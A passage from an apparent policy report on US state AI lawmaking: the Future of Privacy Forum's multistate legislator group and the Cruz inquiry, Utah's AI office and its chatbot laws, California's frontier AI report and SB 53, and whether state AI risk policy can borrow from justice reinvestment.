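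The Forum withdrew on 25 February. In a statement added to its 2024 announcement of the group, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) said that over 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector. Polonetsky wrote that the Forum had neither sought nor received grants for its work with the group or on state legislation. The federal money was for other work, such as privacy-enhancing technologies. He also denied any role in the Texas bill and said Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the conservative group that ran Right on Crime.

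Polonetsky said the Forum was leaving because misperceptions about the group might damage its wider mission. He was also clearly addressing the new administration. He agreed with Vice President Vance that European-style regulation would not work in the United States, and wrote about American companies "winning against China". This was a strange way to show neutrality, but an understandable one for an organization under attack from one party.

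### Senator Cruz's letter

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on 7 April, almost six weeks after the Forum withdrew. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he asked whether federal grants had influenced the Forum's work in the states. He accused it of hiding its support for Biden's order and of refusing to name the group's members apart from the steering committee. He also described the Colorado, Virginia and Texas measures as laws "developed with FPF's assistance".

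Cruz gave the Forum two weeks to supply documents and a list of its meetings with the group since January 2024, including the names and titles of everyone who took part. A full answer would have identified the legislators at the closed sessions.

He had a stake in the dispute because he wanted Congress to limit state regulation of AI, and that summer he negotiated over a proposal to do so. Making state AI bills look like the work of a federally funded pressure group would have helped his case.

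### What is documented and what is disputed

The federal grants and the changes to the website are documented, though UnHerd and Lonsdale report different amounts for the grants. Cruz's letter cites an archived page from December 2024, on which the Forum said the grants would advance the White House order, and a later version with a new title that left this out. The Forum did not announce the change, and Polonetsky's statement did not explain it, although an organization might sensibly stop advertising its support for an order that no longer exists.

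Nobody has shown that the grants paid for the working group. Cruz asked whether they had influenced it but offered no evidence that they had. The charge was serious because federal law generally bars grantees from using such money to lobby state legislators.

The legislators coordinated, as Maroney and the signers of the December letter openly said. Thierer went further, writing for the R Street Institute in March that the group itself had pushed many similarly worded bills. Ball found stronger evidence of copying in the text of Virginia's bill, which exempted AI systems meant for a "narrow procedural task", along with three other categories, in nearly the same words as the European Union's AI Act. This shows where some of the language came from but not who put it there, because legislators could have copied it from the Act or from one another's bills without the Forum's help.

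The main dispute is over what the Forum's staff did. In a 2024 report on state AI bills, the Future of Privacy Forum said it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Tatiana Rice, who handled inquiries from experts wanting to address the group, had submitted comments on Maroney's bill to Connecticut's legislature. According to Ball, members of the group publicly thanked the Forum's staff, who had also written opinion articles broadly supporting the bills.

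The group also discussed pending bills. In January 2025 it heard from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that had been asked to speak about the Connecticut and Texas bills (EPIC, 2025). So the Forum ran a group that discussed the Texas bill, whether or not Forum staff helped write it.

The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, calls the Forum "a key player" in creating the Texas bill. Neither the release nor the letter gives direct evidence of this. The letter also incorrectly calls all three measures laws. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed that state's bill two weeks earlier, and Capriglione had already introduced a much weaker replacement for the Texas bill.

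Most likely, legislators wrote the bills by borrowing from one another and from Europe, and the Forum's staff advised on some of them. That would be a smaller role than the Forum's critics alleged, but a larger one than most people would expect a neutral facilitator to play.

### After the Forum left

The bills mostly did badly, but the Forum's withdrawal was probably not the main reason. Youngkin vetoed Virginia's because he thought it would reduce jobs and investment. The law firm Goodwin (2025) links the Texas bill's rewrite to the Republican victories of November 2024. Governor Greg Abbott signed the narrower version in June 2025.

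Colorado repealed and replaced its law in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. Connecticut's broad bill failed a second time, and Maroney told Pluribus News he would concentrate on AI in employment. The law Connecticut passed in 2026 covers chatbots, young people's safety and developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that New York's senate still passed a broad bill like Colorado's.

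The legislators kept meeting without the Forum. In May 2025, Republicans in the U.S. House proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland Democrat on the steering committee, started asking Republicans who had signed the December letter to oppose the plan, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Capriglione took his objections to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's committee staff.

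The U.S. Senate removed the proposal on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, said the fight had brought state legislators of both parties closer together. Members planned to meet the next day and to discuss the group's formal structure. They found it easier to agree that states should be free to regulate AI than to agree on how to regulate it.

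That September, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy started the State AI Policy Forum, which took over much of the Future of Privacy Forum's role. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) describes its purpose as "knowledge building rather than outcomes". A steering committee of legislators guides the choice of topics, and the centre planned an advisory council of academics. Sessions are by invitation and follow the Chatham House Rule, as the earlier group's did. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* presents the new forum as a fresh start for legislators.

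Little is publicly known about what the Princeton forum has done since its first meeting on 26 September 2025. In March 2026 the centre's executive director, Tithi Chattopadhyay, said she hoped the forum would become a resource for state and local legislators, according to Mercer Times' *Princeton SPIA outlines efforts to inform AI policy and educate future leaders*. The forum avoids model bills, which makes it much harder to blame for one. But legislators still need help turning what they learn there into law, and may have to get that help from lobbyists, advocates or each other.

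Other groups have taken up parts of the work. Future Caucus, a nonprofit for young legislators, runs a twelve-member task force co-chaired by Priestley and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican (Future Caucus, *National Task Force on State AI Policy*). By March 2026 some Democratic legislators were sharing bill language in their own private chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). In October Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, said that Indiana's Republican governor would work with him on an AI framework (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

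### Comparison with justice reinvestment

Both the multistate group and JRI offered legislators of both parties free expertise, but they were set up very differently.

| | Justice reinvestment | Multistate AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Who invited the experts | A state's leaders, in a public letter | Maroney began the group, and the Forum volunteered to run it |
| Whose data they used | The state's own records | Outside experts' research and other states' bills |
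| Who drafted | Legislators or the working group, often with the provider's open help | Individual legislators; the Forum's part is disputed |
| Who paid | The federal government and Pew | The Forum, with mostly private funding |
| Who was named in public | The state's working group | The steering committee and the letter's 62 signers |

Being invited probably mattered most. Pew helped draft three bills in Georgia and had no need to deny it, because the state's leaders had asked for its help. No governor or speaker had asked the Forum for help, so none had a reason to defend it when the criticism began. The Forum had also promised to be neutral, and any help with drafting would have looked like breaking that promise.

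This may be why the similarity of the AI bills was so damaging. JRI's laws were also very similar, but each state had first studied its own prisons, so legislators could present the law as a response to their own state's problems. Capriglione held hearings in Texas, but his critics could still point to his bill's resemblance to Connecticut's bill and EU law.

The AI group also had no forecast of what its members' bills would do. Opponents of the Virginia bill cited an estimate by the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, that it would cost developers nearly $30 million. Ball used estimates suggesting that compliance with the European law might add 5 to 15 percent to what companies spent on AI. These figures were rough, and the European ones predated ChatGPT. But supporters lacked the kind of estimate a JRI working group would have had, one that both sides had already examined.

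The Forum replied that its money was not federal, but a legislator might still have worried that it came from companies the bills would regulate. Ball wrote that the Forum's funders included nearly all the big tech companies, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, though he did not claim that they supported the bills. Pew's money raised a different problem because it paid for advocacy as well as analysis, but prison reform laws would not regulate Pew.

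A better design might not have saved the Forum. In Nebraska the experts were invited and used the state's own data, but opponents of the sentencing changes still came to distrust them. The Forum was also working on a subject that had become a partisan issue nationally.

Members could easily have fixed one weakness by publishing their names while keeping their discussions private. If all the signers of the December letter belonged to the group, about 140 other members had still not been named publicly. Some Republicans might have refused to join on those terms, but the organizers would then have known how much bipartisan support they had.

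## Utah and California: AI experts working for the state

Utah and California had AI experts work under state authority instead of relying on an outside convener like the Future of Privacy Forum. Republican-led Utah created a permanent AI office in 2024. That September, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three prominent scholars to write a report.

### Utah's AI office

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in a law that the governor signed in March 2024. The office opened in July inside the state's commerce department, with Zach Boyd as director, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*. A document from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board lists only four staff: a director, a head of research, a legal and policy analyst, and a head of outreach.

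Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), the office runs a "learning laboratory" to study AI's risks and benefits, evaluate current and proposed rules together with AI companies, and recommend legislation. The office chooses which subjects to study, whereas JRI's analysts worked on problems that state leaders brought to them.

The office's most unusual power is to relax the rules for a company temporarily. A company that fears its product might break a state law can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which may reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation. The relevant agencies must also join the agreement, according to Counsel Stack's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026). The agreement limits the number, type and location of users, and lists the safeguards the company must have. All other laws still apply, and the office can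 remove a company at any time and for any reason, according to the text on FindLaw.

The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing an app that schools could offer teenagers to improve their mental wellness, according to The Enterprise. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two more agreements, one with Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, and one with Doctronic, which handles prescription refills.

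These trials could show Utah how a particular AI product works among the state's own residents, which is evidence that few legislatures have. But the companies choose to apply, and they stand to gain from whatever rules follow. At the launch, one company working on AI for mental health told TechBuzz News (2024) that the more it shared with the office, the better its chance to "shape policy". A small trial is also a poor way to study rare disasters, since a few hundred users may never encounter one.

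### How the office's work led to HB 452

Mental health was one of the office's first subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* links this early work to HB 452, a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. The office has also written a 54-page letter of advice for therapists who use AI.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), HB 452 covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The chatbot must tell people that it is AI. The company behind it can't sell users' data and faces limits on advertising. The state's consumer protection division enforces these rules with fines.

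The law also gives a legal defence to companies that write and follow detailed safety policies, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025). Digital Policy Alert (2025) reports that these policies must follow good clinical practice, involve licensed professionals in reviewing the chatbot, and include ways to catch harmful conversations.

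Nevada banned AI systems from providing mental healthcare the same year. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* praises Utah's lighter rules as part of a wider strategy. Utah's rules may well be better, but the office was never likely to recommend a ban like Nevada's. Its purpose is both to regulate AI and to foster innovation, as Utah News Dispatch's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) notes. It had also signed its first agreement with a company that was building a mental health app.

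The office clearly influenced the bill's subject, but it's harder to say how much of the text its staff wrote. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the final version of HB 452, names only its two sponsors, Representative Jefferson Moss and Senator Kirk Cullimore, both Republicans. The governor signed the bill only six weeks after it was introduced. Republicans had large enough majorities in both chambers to pass it without Democratic votes, so it is weak evidence that an office like this can bring the parties together.

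Legislators gave the office more power in 2026, which suggests they were pleased with it. HB 320, also sponsored by Republicans, lets the office sign agreements that clarify how an existing law applies to a particular AI product. The Better Utah Institute says the bill also opened the programme to courts and other public bodies.

### HB 286 and the White House

In the same 2026 session, Utah's legislators considered a bill on frontier models sponsored by Doug Fiefia, the Republican who co-chairs Future Caucus's AI task force. PYMNTS (2026) describes him as a former Google executive. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), an early version of HB 286, would have protected whistleblowers and made the developers of certain AI models publish plans for public safety and child protection and summaries of their risk assessments.

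California had passed a similar law the previous September, though without the child protection plans. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued for Utah's bill on the grounds that it required little. The bill created no new agency, set no rules for how companies design their products, and gave individuals no new right to sue.

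On 12 February the White House sent Utah's leaders a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), whose only argument was that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill. PPC Land (2026) reported that the memo went to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader and HB 452's Senate sponsor, and called it the first known case of the White House intervening directly with a Republican-led legislature to stop AI regulation.

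The timing surprised some of the bill's supporters. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws in December, but the law firm Mintz (2026) points out that the order's wording suggested child safety laws would be exempt. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a compromise with Republican states. HB 286 combined child safety with rules for frontier developers, so the administration could have objected to only half of it, but the memo didn't identify which half or suggest any changes.

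Fiefia still took the bill to the House floor. He told members about a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He blamed the death on a company rushing out its product. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to circle the bill, or set it aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

The White House's opposition probably stopped HB 286, though some Republicans may also have had doubts. Utah's leaders were still interested in regulating AI. In late February, other AI bills were advancing and Governor Spencer Cox was arguing that states should protect children from AI, according to the news report *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026). More evidence would have done little to help HB 286, because the memo did not dispute any evidence.

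### California's expert group

California's group grew out of the governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. If a model caused harm, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

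Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprints most of his message. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but thought the bill focused too much on a model's size and cost, and too little on how people would use the model. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science".

He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise the state. Their task, as quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, was to help California "develop workable guardrails". Twenty other researchers from the same three institutions helped write the report or advised on it. The group had no legislators, unlike a JRI working group, and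 no formal representatives of industry or the public.

The group asked for outside opinions after it had written a draft. Its 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is more sceptical of them. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment. More than 60 people and organizations responded, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the comments. The group summarized the comments without naming the commenters, so outsiders can't tell whose advice it took.

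Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Much of their evidence was historical. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies had not fully shared what they knew about climate change. The report argued that governments need independent ways to check what an industry says about its own risks, though it did not accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

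For the risks of AI itself, Bommasani and colleagues relied on an international report by 96 experts and on what companies had disclosed about their models. Some of this evidence appeared while they were working, and they added several paragraphs of such findings between the draft and the final report. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

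They had no equivalent of a state's prison records, and they did not forecast what a law would achieve. They also acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether the worst harms were months or decades away. They therefore proposed starting with laws that would produce better evidence. An index had given the major developers an average score of only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about how their models affect the world.

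The report took no position on any bill, but its advice was fairly specific. Developers should publish more about their training data, safety practices, security and testing. The state should protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models, and set up incident reporting that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It should define incidents narrowly at first to avoid receiving more reports than it can handle. To decide which developers to cover, it should avoid ordinary measures of company size, not rely on computing power alone, and make any threshold easy to change.

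### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, which at first mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. After the report came out, he and the Assembly's privacy committee added rules based on it. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener told the committee that he then worked intensively with interested groups and the governor's administration on another round of changes.

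The table compares some of the report's advice with the bill as the committee amended it in July 2025 and with the law Newsom signed on 29 September.

| The report's advice | SB 53 in July | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders assess the risks | Yearly audits from 2030 | Developers describe any use of outside assessors |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
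| Make developers report incidents | To the attorney general within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size | Applies above $100 million in annual revenue | Main duties apply above $500 million |
| Make thresholds easy to update | The attorney general could change them | The technology department advises the legislature |

The law's central requirement survived both rounds. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments with each new frontier model. But the state does not set a standard for the framework, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework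 and following it.

According to the committee's analysis, most of the September changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature had just passed a similar bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. SB 53 also left out protection for independent researchers.

A less noticed change narrowed the definition of an incident. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The final law requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. The report had recommended a narrow definition, but this one seems too narrow, because the state would want to know about a stolen model before anyone used it to hurt people.

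Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored the bill. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help draft it. The expert group did not write the bill, but its main contribution was to give Newsom and Wiener something they could both support after the veto. In the California Governor's Office announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's three leaders said the law moved the state towards the principles in their report, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening them.

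The bill had strong Republican support at first. In May the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0, with all ten Republican senators voting yes (California Legislature, 2025). That vote came before the report, and before most of the rules for developers were in the bill. In September the Assembly passed the rewritten version by 59 to 7 and the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). At least five of the eight senators who voted no had voted for the May version. Some Republicans still supported it, including Diane Dixon, who voted yes in the Assembly (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Democrats had large majorities in both chambers and, like Utah's Republicans, could have passed their bill alone.

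Supporters and opponents both quoted the report. Anthropic, the AI company, backed SB 53 partly because it followed the report's principle of "trust but verify". The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators changed it, and cited the report's warning about thresholds based on company size. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the main rules. This was a fair reading, but the report had also favoured independent assessment, and legislators dropped the audits to satisfy the bill's opponents.

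Other critics thought the law covered too little. According to CalMatters (2025), they complained that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm, and that the law doesn't apply to AI systems governments use to decide who gets benefits. Newsom had asked for a report on frontier models, so some of these subjects were outside the group's task.

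### What SB 53 has produced so far

The law took effect in January 2026, but the public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary each year, anonymized so that it doesn't reveal which companies had incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as 1 January 2027, and the state had not listed any summary by August 2026.

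Large developers must also send the Office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. A company may use a powerful model for its own work long before releasing it, so these summaries could be the most useful documents the law produces. They are also confidential, though the July version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of these risks.

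The companies' frameworks and risk summaries for new models are public, but it's hard to know how much of this is due to SB 53. Anthropic told legislators that it and several competitors already published similar documents. It argued that the law would stop companies from cutting back on safety and disclosure under competitive pressure, which may be the law's main effect. We won't know whether a fine of up to $1 million is enough until a company tries to weaken its commitments or breaks them.

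By 1 January 2027, the technology department must also make its first recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover. The committee had warned that more efficient training could let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power than the law's threshold. If that happens, the department can only advise legislators to change the definition, which would take another bill.

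## What the state cases depended on, and whether AI risk has it

The prison work in Arkansas, Alaska and Nebraska depended on five things:

- a problem that leaders of both parties wanted to solve
- records of the state's own that showed what was causing it
- a way to forecast what a bill would do
- legal authority to act on the findings
- expert help that the state's leaders had asked for and did not have to pay for

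It's hard to say how much each of the five conditions mattered, because JRI's providers looked for states that had them, leaving few others for comparison. Even all five together weren't always enough, since Nebraska had them in 2021 and its working group still split over who belongs in prison. AI risk meets some of the conditions only partly, and how well it meets them depends on which risk legislators want to address.

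### A problem that both parties want to solve

Prisons were a growing expense in state budgets, so a conservative who wanted to spend less and a liberal who wanted fewer prisoners could vote for the same bill for different reasons. AI risk has no line in the budget. It also covers everything from scam calls to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so legislators can easily agree about one risk and disagree about another.

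Some of the best evidence on what each party thinks is now rather old. After emailing legislators about AI in 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff surveyed the same legislators. About 2 percent responded, or 129 offices in 44 states. The table shows some of the answers reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
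| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Overall, 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of 15 points. Legislators already interested in AI were probably also more likely to answer. The large gaps on regulation and police use are more reliable than the apparent agreement on other questions.

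In four case studies, Jacobson and colleagues also looked at what made AI bills partisan. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the tools that estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents doubted there was any bias to fix, so he dropped that requirement and kept one that opened the tools to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped write it, and its members had an interest in it because they lose business when judges release people without bail.

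The same year, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some employers that used AI in hiring to report the race of their applicants. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics took part. A year later, a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped,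 which is plausible. But the second bill also faced much weaker opposition and covered a different subject, so we can't tell from two bills which difference mattered.

They also warn that early agreement may have been shallow. A Democrat might vote for a disclosure rule as a first step toward stricter rules, while a Republican might vote for it to prevent them. All four laws passed before ChatGPT became popular, and none dealt with catastrophic risks.

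By 2026, both Democratic and Republican states were regulating at least one kind of AI, the companion chatbot, which people talk to as a friend or partner. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that only California and New York passed such laws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot isn't human, and cover risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

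This is the closest AI policy has come to having a shared concern like the one about prison costs. It still falls some way short, because the parties mostly passed these laws separately. Only 31 percent of the AI laws passed in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, about the same as the year before. Republican bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight. Federal pressure may also have pushed states towards child safety, since President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws listed it among the areas to leave alone.

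The parties disagree much more about frontier models. California and New York passed safety laws in 2025 for the companies that develop these models. Brennen reports that by July 2026 only Illinois was close to passing a similar law, and its bill also requires yearly outside audits. Democrats control all three states. Some Republicans have sponsored similar bills, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, whose bill failed after the White House opposed it.

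The Democrats who work on these bills have also started to organize through a private chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", which had nine members from seven states in March 2026, none of them Republicans, according to Axios. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, started it after noticing that lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes saying different things. He and his co-sponsor left out of New York's law a section on outside audits that they thought had become too weak. Other members of the chat had worried that the section would become the most any state could ask for. The chat is useful, but only to legislators who already agree on the goal.

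Many conservative legislators get their advice from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which has more than 2,000 members and writes model bills that favour limited government. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) sets out ALEC's case for light regulation and tells legislators to base any rules on facts instead of "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives", a standard that would rule out most laws on catastrophic risk. One of ALEC's model bills would let a state restrict people's use of computing only if the state could show that the restriction was necessary and narrow.

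But the same model bill allows states to act on fraud, deceptive deepfakes, and risk management at critical infrastructure such as power plants. Few Democrats would object to any of these. So the parties share a problem that a provider could work on, but it is mostly people misusing AI, and much less what the most advanced models might do.

### Records that the state owns

Prison analysts could explain what was filling a state's prisons because the state had arrested, sentenced and imprisoned every person it was counting, and so had a complete record of them. A state has no such record of AI, but it does have records of some of the harm AI causes and of its own use of AI.

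| Subject | Records the state has | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consumers | Complaints to the attorney general | Victims who never complain |
| Fraud against the state | Suspicious benefit claims and tax returns | Fraud that nobody noticed |
| Attacks on state systems | Security logs, repair records, recovery costs | Who attacked, and often how |
| The state's own use of AI | Contracts, agency records, appeals against decisions | How a vendor's model works |

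In most of these records, it will be hard to tell whether AI was involved. Someone who loses money to a scam call may not know whether the voice was synthetic. Analysts could still count all scam calls and see whether losses were rising, but they could seldom say how much of the rise AI caused. JRI's analysts had a similar gap in their data in Arkansas, where the state often had no record of why prisoners were leaving late.

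Records of the state's own AI use are probably the easiest to improve. Morabito recommends an AI office, modelled on Utah's, that would list every AI tool state agencies use. Such a list can matter to people's lives. In Idaho, legislators who had been unenthusiastic about the bill on pretrial tools became more interested after the ACLU told them about a lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid decisions.

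A state has very little of the evidence on frontier models. Developers know how their models did in safety tests, how people try to misuse them, whether anyone has stolen a model, and what they use unreleased models for. The federal government has some of this evidence too. Brennen notes that the Trump administration has recently restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds, presumably after seeing evidence that state legislators have not. California now receives confidential reports under SB 53, but a working group in another state would have to rely on what developers publish.

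This would also change who checks the data. In a prison engagement, agencies could correct the analysts' mistakes because the data were theirs. The most important data on frontier models would come from the companies that a bill would regulate, and the analysts would have no other records to compare them with.

### Forecasts that legislators can use

Prison forecasters estimate the population by multiplying admissions by length of stay. These forecasts can be badly wrong, and the six-month forecast in Arkansas missed by about 12 percent. But the state largely controls both admissions and length of stay, so a bill that shortens stays has a fairly predictable effect.

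Nobody has a formula like this for AI risk. To forecast what a safety law would achieve, analysts would have to estimate what future models can do, who would misuse them or lose control of them, how much damage would result, and how much of it the law would prevent. Forecasters have done badly even at predicting what models will be able to do.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

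Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is awkward for a working group, because the most accurate forecasts came from people with a financial interest in AI.

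Some forecasts held up well. Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that the effect has been small. But the mistakes were mostly about what models can do, and a legislator would need to forecast that to write a law on frontier models, because a law takes a year or more to pass and then has to work for several years.

A provider could still help without predicting AI progress. It could work out what a bill would do if progress were slow and if it were fast, and show legislators whether the bill made sense in both cases. It could also forecast what the state controls, such as how quickly agencies repair their systems. Either approach would be less impressive than a single savings figure, but such figures can be misleading, as Alaska and Arkansas show.

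### Legal authority

States run most of the country's prisons and write most of its criminal law, so a legislature that accepted JRI's findings could act on them. A state's power to act on AI is less certain. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws in general, but the president, a federal agency and members of Congress had all tried to limit them.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement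 under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's. Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal targeted, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

EPIC, the privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law in this way. Courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to block the ban while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists free speech as the company's only legal theory, so the case is unlikely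 to decide much about preemption.

The pressure may still have discouraged some legislatures. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109, and Brennen found no clear link between the drop in states and either the party in power or the broadband money a state stood to lose.

Congress could limit the states more firmly. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The act would let a federal official restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would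 also stop states from putting new obligations on developers over such risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The July bill would have blocked new state rules on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois bills. States would have kept their general laws, such as those against fraud, and could still have protected minors, regulated the businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions on what they buy.

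In November Trahan proposed a version that would leave the states much more power. It would set a national minimum and keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

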